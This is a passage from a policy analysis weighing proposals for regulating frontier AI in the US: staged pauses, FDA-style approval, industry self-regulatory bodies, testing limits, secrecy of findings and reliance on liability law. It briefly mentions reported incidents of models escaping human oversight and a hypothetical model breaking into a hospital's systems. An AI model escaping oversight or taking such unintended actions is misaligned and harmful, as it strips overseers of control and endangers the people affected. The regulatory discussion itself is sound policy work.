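The two-step order in the FRONTIER Act is a sensible response to uncertain evidence. Suppose the model would enable a cyberattack costing $50 billion, and a 45-day delay would cost the company and its customers $2 billion. If the delay would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 2 / 50, or 4%. If a permanent ban would cost $25 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded 25 / 50, or 50%. The same uncertain test may therefore justify a short pause but not a ban, and officials can use the pause to repeat the test.

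The weakness of the July bill's emergency power is that it covers only imminent dangers. The bill also told verifiers to assess whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model might fail that assessment without posing an imminent danger, and the emergency power would not apply to it. This test also allows large profits and useful products to justify a danger to people who get neither.

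### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is closest to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as minimum requirements for experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA model would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

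The product to be licensed is hard to define. Every tablet of a drug is the same, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and a customer can give it new abilities by connecting it to new software. Requiring fresh approval for every change would stop useful repairs, but if the regulator ignored changes, the model in use would soon differ from the one it had licensed.

The harms are also deeply uncertain. A drug trial can count heart attacks, but nobody has a list of everything that could go wrong with a new model, or knows how likely each harm is. Some harms may also spread far beyond the user. A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, whereas one user of a model could release a computer virus that damages systems around the world. Finally, many companies share responsibility. One may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, so licensing only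 the first may not address the cause of a harm.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, and think better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could help overcome these problems. Some of the four reasons may also be arguments for approval. If harm from a model can spread quickly, waiting for the first victims is more dangerous than with a drug. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a regulator's last chance to act is before publication.

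A regulator could also use phases like the FDA's without the final yes-or-no decision. A developer might release a model first to a few dozen vetted organisations, then to businesses and finally to the public, and would have to provide more evidence at each stage. The Commerce Department did something similar in June when it let trusted organisations use Mythos 5 before it lifted all its controls. Such a scheme would not cover use inside the developer's company, which is why the SAFE AI draft also requires tests before internal use.

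### Weak measurements and secret results

Any regulator that tests models will be limited by the weaknesses of its tests. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that there is no settled science of evaluating frontier AI. Once models reach the top score on a test, the test stops distinguishing between them, testers seldom report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated as soon as a developer changes the model.

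If a model fails at a hacking task in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who could run it 1,000 times might succeed about 30 times. To be confident that this attacker would succeed no more than about once on average, the regulator would need to see the model fail several thousand times in a row, or have a good reason to think that attackers could not try so often.

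Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. They also recommend admitting that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Certification of this kind is a form of management-based regulation. It suits a changing product, but it can become mere paperwork, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did, unless inspectors also test some models themselves.

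If testers found that a model could disable a power grid, a detailed report would itself be useful to an enemy, a problem that financial regulators have never had. A regulator with early access to every leading laboratory's models would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They warn that officials tend to classify more and more without clear limits. A regulator could then use secrecy to hide its own mistakes.

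They also doubt that public governors alone can protect an industry-funded body, because the governors' interests may change over time even where they form a majority, as at FINRA. Their plan divides the work according to who pays for it. No AI company would pay for the standards that define "safe". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but would have to commit to funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations.

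This would weaken the companies' influence more than Thomas's board would, because the companies would have no say in what counts as safe. It would also be harder to run. Standard-writers who had never worked with the models might ask for tests that evaluators could not perform, and Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a neutral source of funding large enough to pay them.

### Who should write the rules?

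Many advocacy groups reject the idea that industry should write safety rules. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, in a letter to Senate leaders on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go beyond federal standards. They cite incidents in which models escaped human oversight, and argue that the companies have not been fully open about them.

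Thomas's plan partly answers this concern by giving the government the final decision. No rule would take effect without the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor could impose its own rule if the SRO produced nothing adequate by a deadline. But Thomas also notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit the rules of the bodies it supervises. A supervisor with a small staff would probably accept most of what it received, so the companies' first draft would shape much of the final rules. The letter is therefore right that it matters who writes the rules, even if someone else has the legal power to approve them.

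The Cato Institute objects to an AI version of FINRA on different grounds. It fears that one private body would write standards, investigate, judge and punish, and could decide which companies survive. It suggests several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set minimum requirements for all the tests. A public agency would have to impose any serious penalty itself or review it before it took effect.

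The specialised bodies could learn their fields well, and single-purpose models could avoid irrelevant tests. Developers of general-purpose models would benefit less, because they might have to satisfy both the cyber and biological bodies and wait for the slower one. It is also unclear which body would handle the risk of a model escaping human control, because no existing agency specialises in it. Cato warns that companies might look for the most lenient body. CAISI would have to prevent that, and would need many of the staff and powers of the single regulator that Cato wants to avoid.

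### Relying on existing law

Some people think a new regulator is unnecessary because courts can award damages when an AI model causes harm, agencies such as the FDA can regulate AI in their own fields, and states can fill the gaps. The policy analyst Dean Ball drafted a law based partly on this idea. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require frontier developers to be more transparent and would strengthen the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. It would also create a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules, which would give states a smaller role.

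There is a reasonable case for waiting to create a regulator. One designed in 2026 might spend years testing for the wrong dangers, whereas courts respond to harms that have already happened. Developers also know more about their models than officials do, which Shavell gives as a reason to prefer liability to regulation.

The other parts of that analysis favour regulation. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Judges would also have to decide what a careful developer would have done, although the industry has no agreed standard of care.

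The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If this liability covered even careful developers and a model broke into a hospital's computers, the victim would not have to identify a mistake in the model's training. The rule would help less against a criminal who deliberately used a model to cause harm.

Relying on existing law would not necessarily reduce government control either. Officials who fear that a model is dangerous can still look for an existing power that might apply, as they did with Fable 5. The developer may then learn what standard it had to meet only when it receives the letter ordering it to shut the model down.
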